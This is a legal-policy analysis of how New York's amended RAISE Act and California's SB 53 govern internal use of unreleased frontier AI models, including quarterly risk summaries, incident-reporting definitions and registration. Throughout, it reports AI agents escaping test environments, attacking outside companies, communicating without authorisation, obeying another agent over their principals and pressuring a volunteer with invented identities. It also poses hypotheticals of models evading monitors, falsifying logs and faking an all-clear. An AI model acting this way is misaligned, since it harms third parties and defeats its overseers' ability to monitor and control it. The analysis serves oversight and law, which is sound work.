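The argument resumed in July after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who said that the unreleased model involved appeared to have reached "critical", the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston added that a model able to operate for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the protections for large-scale internal deployment were. He accepted that the definition of "critical" was open to dispute,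 because it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the definition, but promised a technical report once its review was complete.

Between the two disputes, OpenAI changed which document served as its framework for California. By July it was the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose top tier for cyber risk closely matches the "critical" definition but carries no express pledge to halt development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still requires safeguards during development at the critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans", but that commitment is voluntary. A regulator would now find it harder to treat a broken pledge to halt as a failure to comply with OpenAI's California framework.

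A regulator could argue that OpenAI's legal framework incorporates some of the promises in its older voluntary one, because the legal framework refers readers to the voluntary one for more detail on governance and describes the two as jointly setting out OpenAI's practices. In New York, the rule on misleading statements will also cover any material statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. A company could therefore violate the Act without breaching its legal framework if it told the public it was following its voluntary policy while using an unreleased model in breach of that policy.

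## The internal-use risk summaries sent to the state

A company's published framework describes its general approach to assessing internal use, but the company sends its findings to the state in confidence. In the New York State Senate's print of the amended text, section 1422(2) requires a large frontier developer to send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" to the Office, the unit of New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the Act. The developer must file every three months unless the Office agrees to another schedule.

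The 2025 text had no such duty and left the test results with the company, so on this point the amended text gives the state more information about in-house models.

The investor-funded laboratory with little revenue does not have to file, because the duty applies only to large frontier developers. Model M's developer has to file whether or not it has deployed the model. If staff keep using Model M after its release, assessments of that use still belong in the summaries.

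The Office must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries. It opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, initially for registration and behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Office could also use the portal for the summaries, but the statute lets it choose the channel. The Act lets the Office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of incident reports, but not in place of the summaries.

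### Whether a developer must make an assessment

The phrase "any assessment" could mean that a developer has to summarise whatever assessments it makes, so a developer that makes none sends nothing. Alternatively, the duty to send a summary every three months could imply a duty to make an assessment.

The narrower reading fits the words better, since the drafters could easily have written that a developer "shall assess" the risk. The best argument for the wider reading is that a company could otherwise avoid the duty by not looking for risks. The legislature's findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but a finding about disclosure is weak support for a duty to run tests. No court or agency has decided the question.

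The framework duty fills much of this gap. A company must follow its own framework, and a framework saying that the company made no assessments of internal use would be unlikely to meet the requirement to describe them in detail. Every large frontier developer therefore needs some process for assessing internal use, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to do so. xAI's framework, for example, promises a full assessment at least once a year. A company that made only one assessment a year would have something new to summarise in only one quarter out of four.

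The statute does not require a company to tell the Office when it has nothing to summarise. If a quarter passes without a filing, the Office cannot tell whether the company made no assessment, forgot to file or hid a bad result. A one-line statement that no assessment was made would solve the problem, and the Office could probably use its rulemaking power to require such a statement.

In another respect, "any assessment" is broad. The public transparency report covers only assessments that the developer made under its framework, but section 1422(2) covers others too. Suppose a security engineer at Model M's developer studies whether coding agents could switch off the company's logs, and writes a memo concluding that they could and that a major cyberattack might follow. Her memo is an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even though no framework called for it. An outside evaluator's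 study would probably count too, because the statute does not specify who must have made the assessment. The 2025 text's duty to keep test records, by contrast, would arguably not have covered her memo.

An assessment that finds only a small risk is still best read as an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer might also argue that it isn't one, because the Act defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and the assessment found no material risk. But nobody knows whether a risk is material until after the assessment. The sentence about the confidential channel also refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which naturally includes those that find little or no risk.

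### What a summary has to contain

Section 1422 lists no required items for the summaries, although it lists four for incident reports, including the date and a short description. A developer does not have to name the model, say how many staff use it, describe their tasks or attach the assessment itself.

Suppose Model M's developer sends a single sentence: "In February we assessed internal use of our frontier models under our framework and judged the risk acceptable." The Office would learn almost nothing. The developer could argue that by including a result it had done more than the statute requires, because the transparency report provision lists "assessments" and their "results" separately, while section 1422(2) mentions only assessments. The attorney general could answer that an account of an assessment is not a summary if it omits the findings. That answer seems right, and a court would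 probably also expect some of the reasoning. But the statute doesn't specify whether one page is enough or twenty are needed.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to these summaries, since it does not distinguish public statements from confidential ones. If Model M evaded a monitor in December and the summary reports only that monitoring "performed well overall", the developer may have broken the law. But the Office would struggle to find out, because section 1422 gives it no right to see the underlying assessment.

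Section 1422 does not expressly require the Office to read the summaries either. The Office must review the incident reports that developers submit, but neither the Act nor SB 53 has a matching provision for summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For internal use, both states require disclosure but leave officials to decide whether to do most of the verification.

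New York also has few officials for this work. Governor Hochul announced the Office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A handful of people can read a few companies' summaries every quarter, but judging whether a laboratory's escape test was sound takes specialist knowledge.

### Who sets the schedule

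A developer that wants to file less often than every three months must request another reasonable schedule in writing and get the Office's agreement. Until the Office agrees, the three-month interval applies. Only the developer can request a change, so the Office cannot use this sentence of the Act to demand monthly summaries.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also sets a three-month interval, but allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The developer must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of that schedule in writing, but does not need its agreement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, likewise describes the schedule as one the developer specifies.

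In California, the schedule only has to be reasonable. Suppose Model M's developer told California in October 2026 that it would file every October. Its first summary covering Model M would arrive in October 2027, six months after the public release. California could object that a year is too long for a model that changes every month, but it might have to go to court to prove it. In New York, the Office could refuse to agree to the schedule.

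Some law firms have obscured the difference between the two states' rules. Cooley correctly notes that New York's regulator must agree to another schedule, but adds that the rule "matches the TFAIA's requirements" (the TFAIA is SB 53). Davis Polk also describes New York's rule correctly. A company that thought the two rules were identical might choose its own schedule for both states and miss a filing in New York.

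Both statutes also mention "written updates, as appropriate", but do not make clear what the developer has to update. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the updates as part of the duty to report on risk. But the phrase comes directly after the words about communicating a schedule, which suggests that it means changes to the schedule. The difference would matter if a company filed once a year and further training made Model M far more dangerous in the second month. Only Wiley's reading would require the developer to tell the Office before the year was over.

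### Who may read a summary

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The Office, in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer requests it and the Office must agree | Developer specifies it |
| Precautions to limit access | "All reasonable precautions" | "All necessary precautions" |
| Staff with access | Those "authorized to know" | Those with "a specific need to know" |
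| Transfer to other government bodies | Expressly allowed | Not among the transfers the law lists |
| Public-records exemption | Refers to section 1421, though the filing duty is in section 1422 | Refers to the section containing the filing duty |

New York's Office may send summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, taking account of factors such as continuing risks and the need to coordinate. It may also consider the risk to trade secrets and security, whereas California officials must "strongly consider" that risk before they transfer a report. California's list of transferable documents includes incident reports and employees' reports but omits the internal-use summaries. The omission may not ban their transfer, but together with the "specific need to know" rule, it suggests that the summaries should normally stay with the office where the developer filed them.

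The Office must consider sending summaries to the attorney general where appropriate. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A summary could therefore become evidence against the company that wrote it. If Model M's developer reported that staff had kept using the model after a failed test, and the developer's framework prohibited such use, the summary would be strong evidence of the violation.

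The public may eventually see some of this information in aggregate. From 2028 the Office must produce an annual report that includes anonymised information about incidents. The Office can choose to add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include patterns in the summaries.

### An exemption that refers to the wrong section

Section 1422(6) exempts certain documents from New York's Freedom of Information Law, under which anyone can request records from state agencies. The exemption covers "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" under section 1421. But developers file the summaries under section 1422, and section 1421 does not require them to send the state any report on internal use.

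The mismatch probably came from California's SB 53, which places the filing duty in the same section as the framework and has an exemption that refers to that section. New York's drafters moved the duty into the section on reporting but seem to have kept the structure of California's reference.

Suppose a newspaper requests Model M's summaries in May 2027 and argues that the exemption does not cover them. The Office could reply that "pursuant to" describes the assessments, not the filing. A company that assesses internal use under its framework does so pursuant to section 1421, because that section requires the framework. This reading makes sense of the words and protects most summaries, but it may not protect a summary of the engineer's memo, because no framework required the memo.

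The Office could also argue that the legislature made an obvious mistake. Unless the exemption covers the summaries, its words about internal use apply to almost nothing. The confidential channel and limits on access would also make little sense if anyone could request the summaries afterwards. A court would probably accept this argument.

If it did not, the Freedom of Information Law's general exemptions would still protect much of a typical summary. They cover trade secrets, business information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position, and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. But the Office would normally have to justify withholding particular passages. An account of how Model M evaded a monitor would probably stay secret, but a sentence saying that the developer made two assessments that quarter might be released.

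A separate sentence exempts "any report" that the Office transfers to another government body. The newspaper could argue that a summary may not be a report, because the same provision mentions "reports" and "summaries" separately. But in Section 1422(2), "reports related to internal use" seems to include summaries. Protecting the attorney general's copy while releasing the Office's own would also be strange. The legislature could remove most of the doubt by changing the section number.

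### A proposal to share reports among states

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. Narayan writes that some of the most serious risks may arise before release, because laboratories often run more advanced models in-house, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan's example is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's unreleased model, running with the usual cyber safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and cooperated to reach the internet.

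New York's statute supports the claim that the state needs no new law to send the summaries outside the state. The Office may transfer them to "other governmental entities", and nothing in that phrase limits it to entities in New York. Singer and colleagues list Illinois and New York as states that followed California's model, so Illinois would be an obvious recipient.

Receiving the summaries is harder than sending them, because New York's exemption applies to requests under New York's public-records law, and an agency in another state would need an exemption under its own law. California's exemption covers assessments reported under California's statute, so it might not cover a summary from New York. California also lacks express authority to send its own summaries to other states. Summaries might therefore go mostly from New York to other states until those states changed their laws.

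A quarterly summary would also have been too slow to warn anyone of an attack that lasted five days. It would instead be useful for informing several states beforehand that a company was running capable agents with safeguards off, if the company chose to include that detail.

### The arguments over secrecy

The California Legislature justified confidentiality by finding that assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is persuasive for technical details. A summary explaining how Model M evaded a monitor could help an intruder evade it too, and one describing the model's skill at finding software flaws would make its weights a more attractive target for thieves.

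Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since a developer that expects newspapers to quote its summary has a reason to make it bland. That argument is weaker in New York, where the summary may go to the official who can sue the developer.

However, secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking a company's reasoning or noticing that two companies drew opposite conclusions from similar tests. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature recognised that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier capabilities. Lawmakers could have chosen less secrecy by having companies publish the summaries with redactions, as both states already allow for frameworks, or by delaying publication until the model's release.

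The security argument does not justify hiding whether a company has filed. California's filing duty took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's portal accepts "periodic summaries" of internal-use assessments, according to the Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company with assessments to report each quarter would have owed about three summaries by early October. But SB 53 does not require the state to publish how many summaries it has received or from whom, and the annual report due from January 2027 covers incidents, not summaries. A list of companies and filing dates would expose no weakness in any model, and it would help outsiders see which companies were examining their internal use.

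### Model M's six months

Suppose Model M's developer assesses the model's internal use in October 2026, when staff begin using it; again in December, after it evades a monitor; and again in February 2027, after further training. The developer files with California at the end of each quarter, so at the end of December it sends a summary of the October and December assessments. It sends nothing to New York, because the amended text is not yet in effect.

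The Act sets no date for the first New York summary. Counting three months from 1 January 2027 gives a deadline of about 1 April, just after the in-house period ends and just before Model M goes on sale. The February assessment clearly belongs in that summary, while the earlier two are less certain. The phrase "any assessment" has no time limit, and the developer may still be relying on its December findings. But "every three months" suggests that each summary covers the period since the last one, and courts are usually reluctant to apply a new duty to earlier events without clear wording.

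If the developer leaves out the earlier assessments, the Office may not learn about the December evasion unless the February assessment discusses it. If the six months had instead begun on 1 January 2027, the first summary would have been due three months before release.

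## Which incidents in unreleased models must be reported

A quarterly summary can reach the Office months after something goes wrong. Both New York texts also require a developer to report certain events within 72 hours, whether or not it has deployed the model. The 2025 text called these events safety incidents, and an event could qualify even if no one was harmed. The amended text calls them critical safety incidents, and its definition excludes most of what can go wrong inside a laboratory unless someone is hurt.

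### The two definitions

The left-hand definition below comes from the New York State Senate's printing of S6953-B, and the right-hand one comes from its *Section 1420* (2026) and the reporting rules in section 1422.

| | Safety incident (2025 text) | Critical safety incident (amended text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large developer | Any frontier developer |
| A disaster that has happened | Known critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised |
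| Model weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape | Unauthorised access, modification or removal, if death or bodily injury results |
| A model acting on its own | Autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" | Loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Failed controls | Critical failure of any technical or administrative control | Only where the model deceives the developer to subvert them |
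| Unauthorised use of a model | Covered | Not covered |
| Proof of risk | "Demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, except for known critical harm | "Materially increased" risk, for deception only |
| Recipient | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The Office |

The amended text is wider in one respect, because it requires an investor-funded laboratory with little revenue to report critical safety incidents, even though the laboratory does not have to file summaries. But the fines for not reporting apply only to large frontier developers.

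"Death or bodily injury" has no minimum, so one broken wrist is enough. Harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, on the most natural reading, counts only if a disaster of the full statutory size happens. A cyberattack that destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, since the threshold is $1 billion. A $5 billion fall in the victim's share value would not qualify either, because section 1423 excludes lost equity from property damage. The attorney general could argue that a smaller harm counts if the event might have become a catastrophe, but that does not fit the word "materialization" well.

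The 2025 text relied on "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" to filter out trivial events. "Demonstrable" suggests evidence that the developer could show to others, such as logs, rather than just an engineer's unease. "Increased" is harder to interpret because the text set no baseline. Suppose tests in October show that Model M can break into a well-defended network, and in December it breaks into one that nobody asked it to touch. The developer could argue that it already knew about the ability, so the risk had not increased. The attorney general could answer that the tests only showed what Model M could do on request, so the December break-in was new evidence that it would act unasked. The attorney general has the better argument, because a company can more easily avoid requesting a dangerous act than prevent an unrequested one.

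### Who is the user when a model acts unasked?

The 2025 text did not define "user". It makes more sense to count an employee as a user whenever she gives the model a task than to count only customers. A developer could conclude that only customers are users because the definition of a safety and security protocol mentioned a model evading the control of "its large developer or user", which treats them as different people. It could then conclude that the rule on autonomous behaviour did not apply to an unreleased model. But if Model M has no users, nothing it does in-house is at a user's request, so all its autonomous behaviour meets that part of the test.

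The remaining question is how much the engineer's request covers. Suppose she asks Model M to speed up some training code, and it takes computing power from another team's experiment to do so. Model M is still carrying out her request, but in a way she did not choose. If a request covered every way of fulfilling it, very little would fall into the category, because agents almost always act in pursuit of some task. A workable reading would limit the request to conduct that the engineer expressly or implicitly allowed.

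Instructions can also come from another model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 one agent hesitated to run code on an outside company's systems, then went ahead after a second agent told it to. If the second agent counted as a user, agents could make requests of one another and nothing they did would count as unrequested. A court would surely look for a person who gave the first instruction.

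### Deceiving the developer

Under the amended text, a model's deception of its developer is the only event reportable before any harm occurs. It must meet five conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques, so open disobedience does not qualify.
- It used them against the frontier developer, not against a customer or a stranger.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
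- This happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Fooling an automated monitor should count as deceiving the developer, because the developer relies on the monitor to know what the model is doing. The model's purpose is harder to prove. The best evidence is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this reasoning can mislead. After Claude models attacked real companies during tests, Anthropic first said the models had believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

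The exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer. A test of hacking skill is therefore not excluded merely because it is a test. If Model M falsifies its logs during a hacking exercise, the developer may have to report it. If Model M does the same in a test designed to elicit log falsification, the developer need not report it, even if it happens in 90 runs out of 100, though the result may still belong in the next quarterly summary. The 2025 text had no such exclusion, and a developer might have had to report an alarming result from a staged test within three days.

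### What starts the 72 hours

Under section 1422, in the New York State Senate's print of the amending bill, the 72 hours run from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose an engineer at Model M's developer learns such facts at nine o'clock on Monday, 1 March 2027, and a committee confirms the incident on Friday. The safer reading is that the report is due at nine o'clock on Thursday. The developer might argue that "or" lets it count from Friday, but then any company could postpone its determination and the reference to reasonable belief would have no effect. The 2025 text had a similar pair of triggers.

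California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the engineer's findings on 1 March count as discovery, the report to California is due on 16 March, twelve days after the report to New York. If discovery requires the committee's confirmation, the gap is longer.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The 2025 text required all but the last. A developer could meet that requirement by ticking a box, without saying whether the model was unreleased or what staff were doing with it. "Associated with" is broad enough to cover an attack by outsiders on a copy that employees were using. A developer that later discovers more "may" file an amended report, so it apparently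 has no duty to correct an early account that understated the incident.

Both states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This leaves an odd gap, because stolen weights become a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. Suppose thieves take Model M and the developer learns that they will use it to attack a hospital tomorrow. Read literally, the Act does not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient is hurt, though other laws might.

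Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, which the 2025 text did not provide for. An employee or a hacked company could therefore file a report when the developer has not, but the Office does not have to review it.

### A copied model and a disabled monitor

Suppose that in February 2027 an employee copies Model M's weights to a private drive and takes the drive home. Under the 2025 text, this would be theft or misappropriation, and it would have to be reported only if it was demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The attorney general would want to know what Model M can do, whether the drive was encrypted and whether anyone else had it. If tests had shown that Model M could help a novice make a pathogen, the case for reporting would be strong.

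Under the amended text, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee sells the weights in March, and in August the buyers shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in August. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to connect the death with its model. Any lies the employee tells in the meantime don't make the theft reportable, because only deception by the model counts.

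Now suppose a research agent running on Model M stops a monitoring program because it is slowing an experiment. Under the 2025 text, this might have been both autonomous behaviour and a critical failure of a control, again subject to proof of increased risk. Under the amended text, whether the developer must report it depends on how the agent stops the program. If the agent records the command in the ordinary log, where staff can see it, it has deceived no one and no report is required. If it leaves a substitute running that shows a false all-clear, it has deceived the developer to subvert monitoring. The developer would still have to decide whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and would need to know what the agent did while unmonitored and which systems it could reach.

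### OpenAI's internal model and Hugging Face

The incidents described below show how the definitions would apply to real facts, but neither version of the Act was in force when they happened. The 2025 text was, by its wording, in force for eight days in March 2026, and the amended text has not yet taken effect.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure, updated on 28 July, that the unreleased model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face "was never intended for public release". After getting out of their test environment, the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services, though some agents declined to take part.

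This was very probably a safety incident as the 2025 text defined it. OpenAI's controls had failed, and the agents attacked a business when the company had asked them only to solve test problems. The phrase "arguably unauthorized" appears in one agent's reasoning about the attack. OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which is close to the statutory wording.

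The amended definition is much harder to meet. OpenAI's account describes no deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage, so the incident could qualify only as deception. The company identified four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting with impossible ones, unauthorised communication and adopting one another's goals. None of these is necessarily deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that an agent posing as an authorised user deceives the company that runs the system. A court might instead require an attempt to mislead the people or programs monitoring the agent. On the published facts, the second view seems more likely to prevail, in which case the incident would not be reportable.

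Neither definition applies if McCandlish of Anthropic is right that the compute threshold left the incident unregulated, because the model would then not be a frontier model. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to its released GPT-5.6 Sol, but that description does not include a count of operations.

The dates also show why it matters whose knowledge starts the 72 hours.

| When | What OpenAI's staff knew | 72 hours end | California's 15 days end |
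|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access | Around the start of June | First half of June |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after agents disrupted an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led to an investigation | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

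The intrusion into Hugging Face had not yet happened in May, so only the two later dates could start the reporting period for it. But under the 2025 text, the earlier breaches might themselves have been safety incidents. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the messages or grasp their significance. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so the team's observations in May may have been enough to start the reporting period for those breaches. A report in early June would have reached New York more than a month before the attack.

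### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in an exercise without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left it connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

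Under the 2025 text, these cases would depend on what the user requested. Anthropic emphasises that the models pursued no goals beyond their assigned exercises, and none of the prompts defined which systems were in scope. These points help the company most with Opus 4.7, which attacked something with the name given in its instructions, and least with the research model, whose victims had no connection with the exercise.

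Anthropic's assessment supports arguments on both sides of whether the incidents showed increased risk. The company writes that they do not represent a new kind of misalignment, which suggests that they confirmed a known risk. But it also says they changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, which is hard to distinguish from learning that the risk was greater than it had thought.

Under the amended text, the deciding element is again deception. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and reported no injuries. The case of Mythos 5 is slightly less clear. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor over the record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Analysis of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that its statements might not match its internal state. But that monitor was not running during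 the incident, and misleading reasoning does not prove a purpose to subvert oversight. On these facts, Anthropic would probably not have to report. The status of the Opus models is also uncertain, since most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold.

The January incident shows a gap in both texts. Neither requires a developer to search its records, so a company that doesn't search may never learn the facts that start the 72 hours. Anthropic learned of the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the fourth about seven months after it happened, when it discovered transcripts that the search had missed.

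### The British test and the borrowed login

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

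The agent clearly deceived the volunteer, but the amended text requires deception of the frontier developer. AISI is not the developer either, so even an agent that had falsified AISI's logs would not have subverted "the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer". As evaluators do more of the testing of unreleased models, this wording excludes more of what the tests find. The 2025 text would probably have covered the event as autonomous behaviour, with AISI's testers as the users. Anthropic, not AISI, would have had to report it. AISI detected the activity on 28 July. The 72-hour reporting period would have begun when AISI told Anthropic, but AISI's summary does not give that date.

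In April, members of a private online forum used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, reportedly through the login of someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They gained access on the day Anthropic announced a limited testing release. The 2025 text listed unauthorised use. A source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, but without knowing what they did with it, nobody can say whether the episode was demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amended text has no category for this episode, in which the group used the model but, as far as is known, did not obtain its weights.

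### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

Injury is easier to establish than increased risk. A developer can know within 72 hours that a person is in hospital, but experts may argue for months over whether an agent's odd behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely. AISI urges caution about its own results, which come from a few events under unusual conditions.

Another concern is the number of reports a broad duty could produce. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If a company facing large fines reported every doubtful case, the Office's few staff could miss the serious ones. A broad duty might also discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, since each test could produce something to report. New York's copying of California's definition also spares companies from judging the same event by two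 standards.

These arguments justify some filter, but not necessarily an injury condition. The second stage of Anthropic's scan left the same four incidents and found no others of similar severity, and four reports would not overwhelm any office. The 2025 text also had a filter. It was vague, but the state could have clarified it by listing examples.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues that governments know far less about AI than companies do, and that mandatory reporting of serious events narrows the gap. The institute considers it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The New York legislature's findings support this criticism. According to them, timely reporting lets the government monitor emerging capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public", which is difficult if reports arrive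 only after someone has been injured.

Luck also plays a large part in whether an incident causes injury. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the volunteer had been less careful, the same model behavior would have had a much worse result. A definition based on injury classifies those two outcomes differently, although they reveal the same danger.

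OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published their findings without a New York law forcing them to, which a defender of the amended text could point out. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, and Anthropic began its search after that. An incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to disclose it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had separately described the same unreleased model escaping an internal environment, which the public learned of because OpenAI chose to write about it.

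Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The FRONTIER Act's wider definition

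A federal bill would remove the injury conditions. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), has nearly the same four categories as New York's law, but it would make unauthorised access to weights and loss of control reportable even if no one is killed or injured.

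The employee who takes Model M home would therefore trigger a federal report. The Hugging Face attack probably would too, depending on what "loss of control" means, which the bill does not define. If it means a model acts outside the limits its developer set, OpenAI lost control as soon as its agents reached the internet. If it means the developer can no longer stop the model, OpenAI could argue that it never lost control, because it began shutting down the tests once it noticed the activity. The first meaning fits the bill better, since a duty to report only unstoppable models would rarely apply.

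It is less clear whether Anthropic's incidents meet the definition. The models did not break through a barrier, because the partner's mistake had left the internet open, but they acted on systems that Anthropic never meant them to touch. The British test is even less clear, because AISI deliberately granted internet access. The forum members' use of Mythos Preview would still not meet the definition unless they reached the weights.

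For stolen weights, the bill is even broader than the 2025 text because it does not require evidence of increased risk. If an intern opens a folder of Model M's weights by mistake and closes it at once, the developer has arguably had a critical safety incident and must report it to the government. In other respects the bill is narrower, since the 2025 text also covered unauthorised use and failed controls. If the bill kept its categories but also required demonstrable risk, developers would still have to report the theft of weights but not a mistake like the intern's.

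The federal deadline would also be 72 hours, but it would run only from reasonable belief, so a company could not delay reporting by saying it had not yet made its own determination. The federal 24-hour rule would work better than New York's because developers would have to warn law enforcement about stolen weights even if no one had been hurt yet. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and would state whether internal use was involved. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, so New York could get information that its own definition leaves out.

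None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's amended text takes effect.

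## Registration, penalties and new rules

Customers cannot notice problems with a model that a company uses only in-house, so New York has to learn of a breach from the company's own filings, its employees or anyone the model harms. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James's office publicised a portal for technology workers who have information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports.

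Large companies must register, so the state will know which ones to ask for information, but the amended text does not give the Office power to inspect laboratories.

### A register of companies, not models

Under section 1428, as printed by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the Office's costs. The 2025 text had no such requirement, and according to Davis Polk, neither does California's law.

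A company that has not released a model still has to register if its revenue is high enough, because training a model counts as developing it and staff use counts as operating it. Model M's developer must register by 1 January 2027, three months before the model goes on sale. The investor-funded laboratory with little revenue does not have to register.

The statement covers the company's names, its main address, its New York offices, its owners and three people the state can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The listed items do not include which models the company has or what its staff do with them.

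The Office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. If a company has never released a frontier model, its name on the list would suggest that it is training or using one. The list doesn't show what models a company keeps in-house if it already sells frontier models.

The Office could also use the disclosure statement to ask whether staff are using an unreleased frontier model, and for what, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the Office". That phrase would add little if the Office could ask only for the items the Act lists, though a company might object that those items show what the statement is for and so limit the questions. If the Office did ask about internal use, a material change in the answers would require a new filing, so it would learn of major changes between renewals. The Act's public-records exemption does not mention disclosure statements,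 so a company would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep its answers private.

### A thousand dollars a day

After notice and a hearing, the Office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of costs. If Model M's developer did not register until the release, the fines for the 90 days from 1 January to 31 March would total $90,000, which is less than half an hour's earnings at $2 billion a year.

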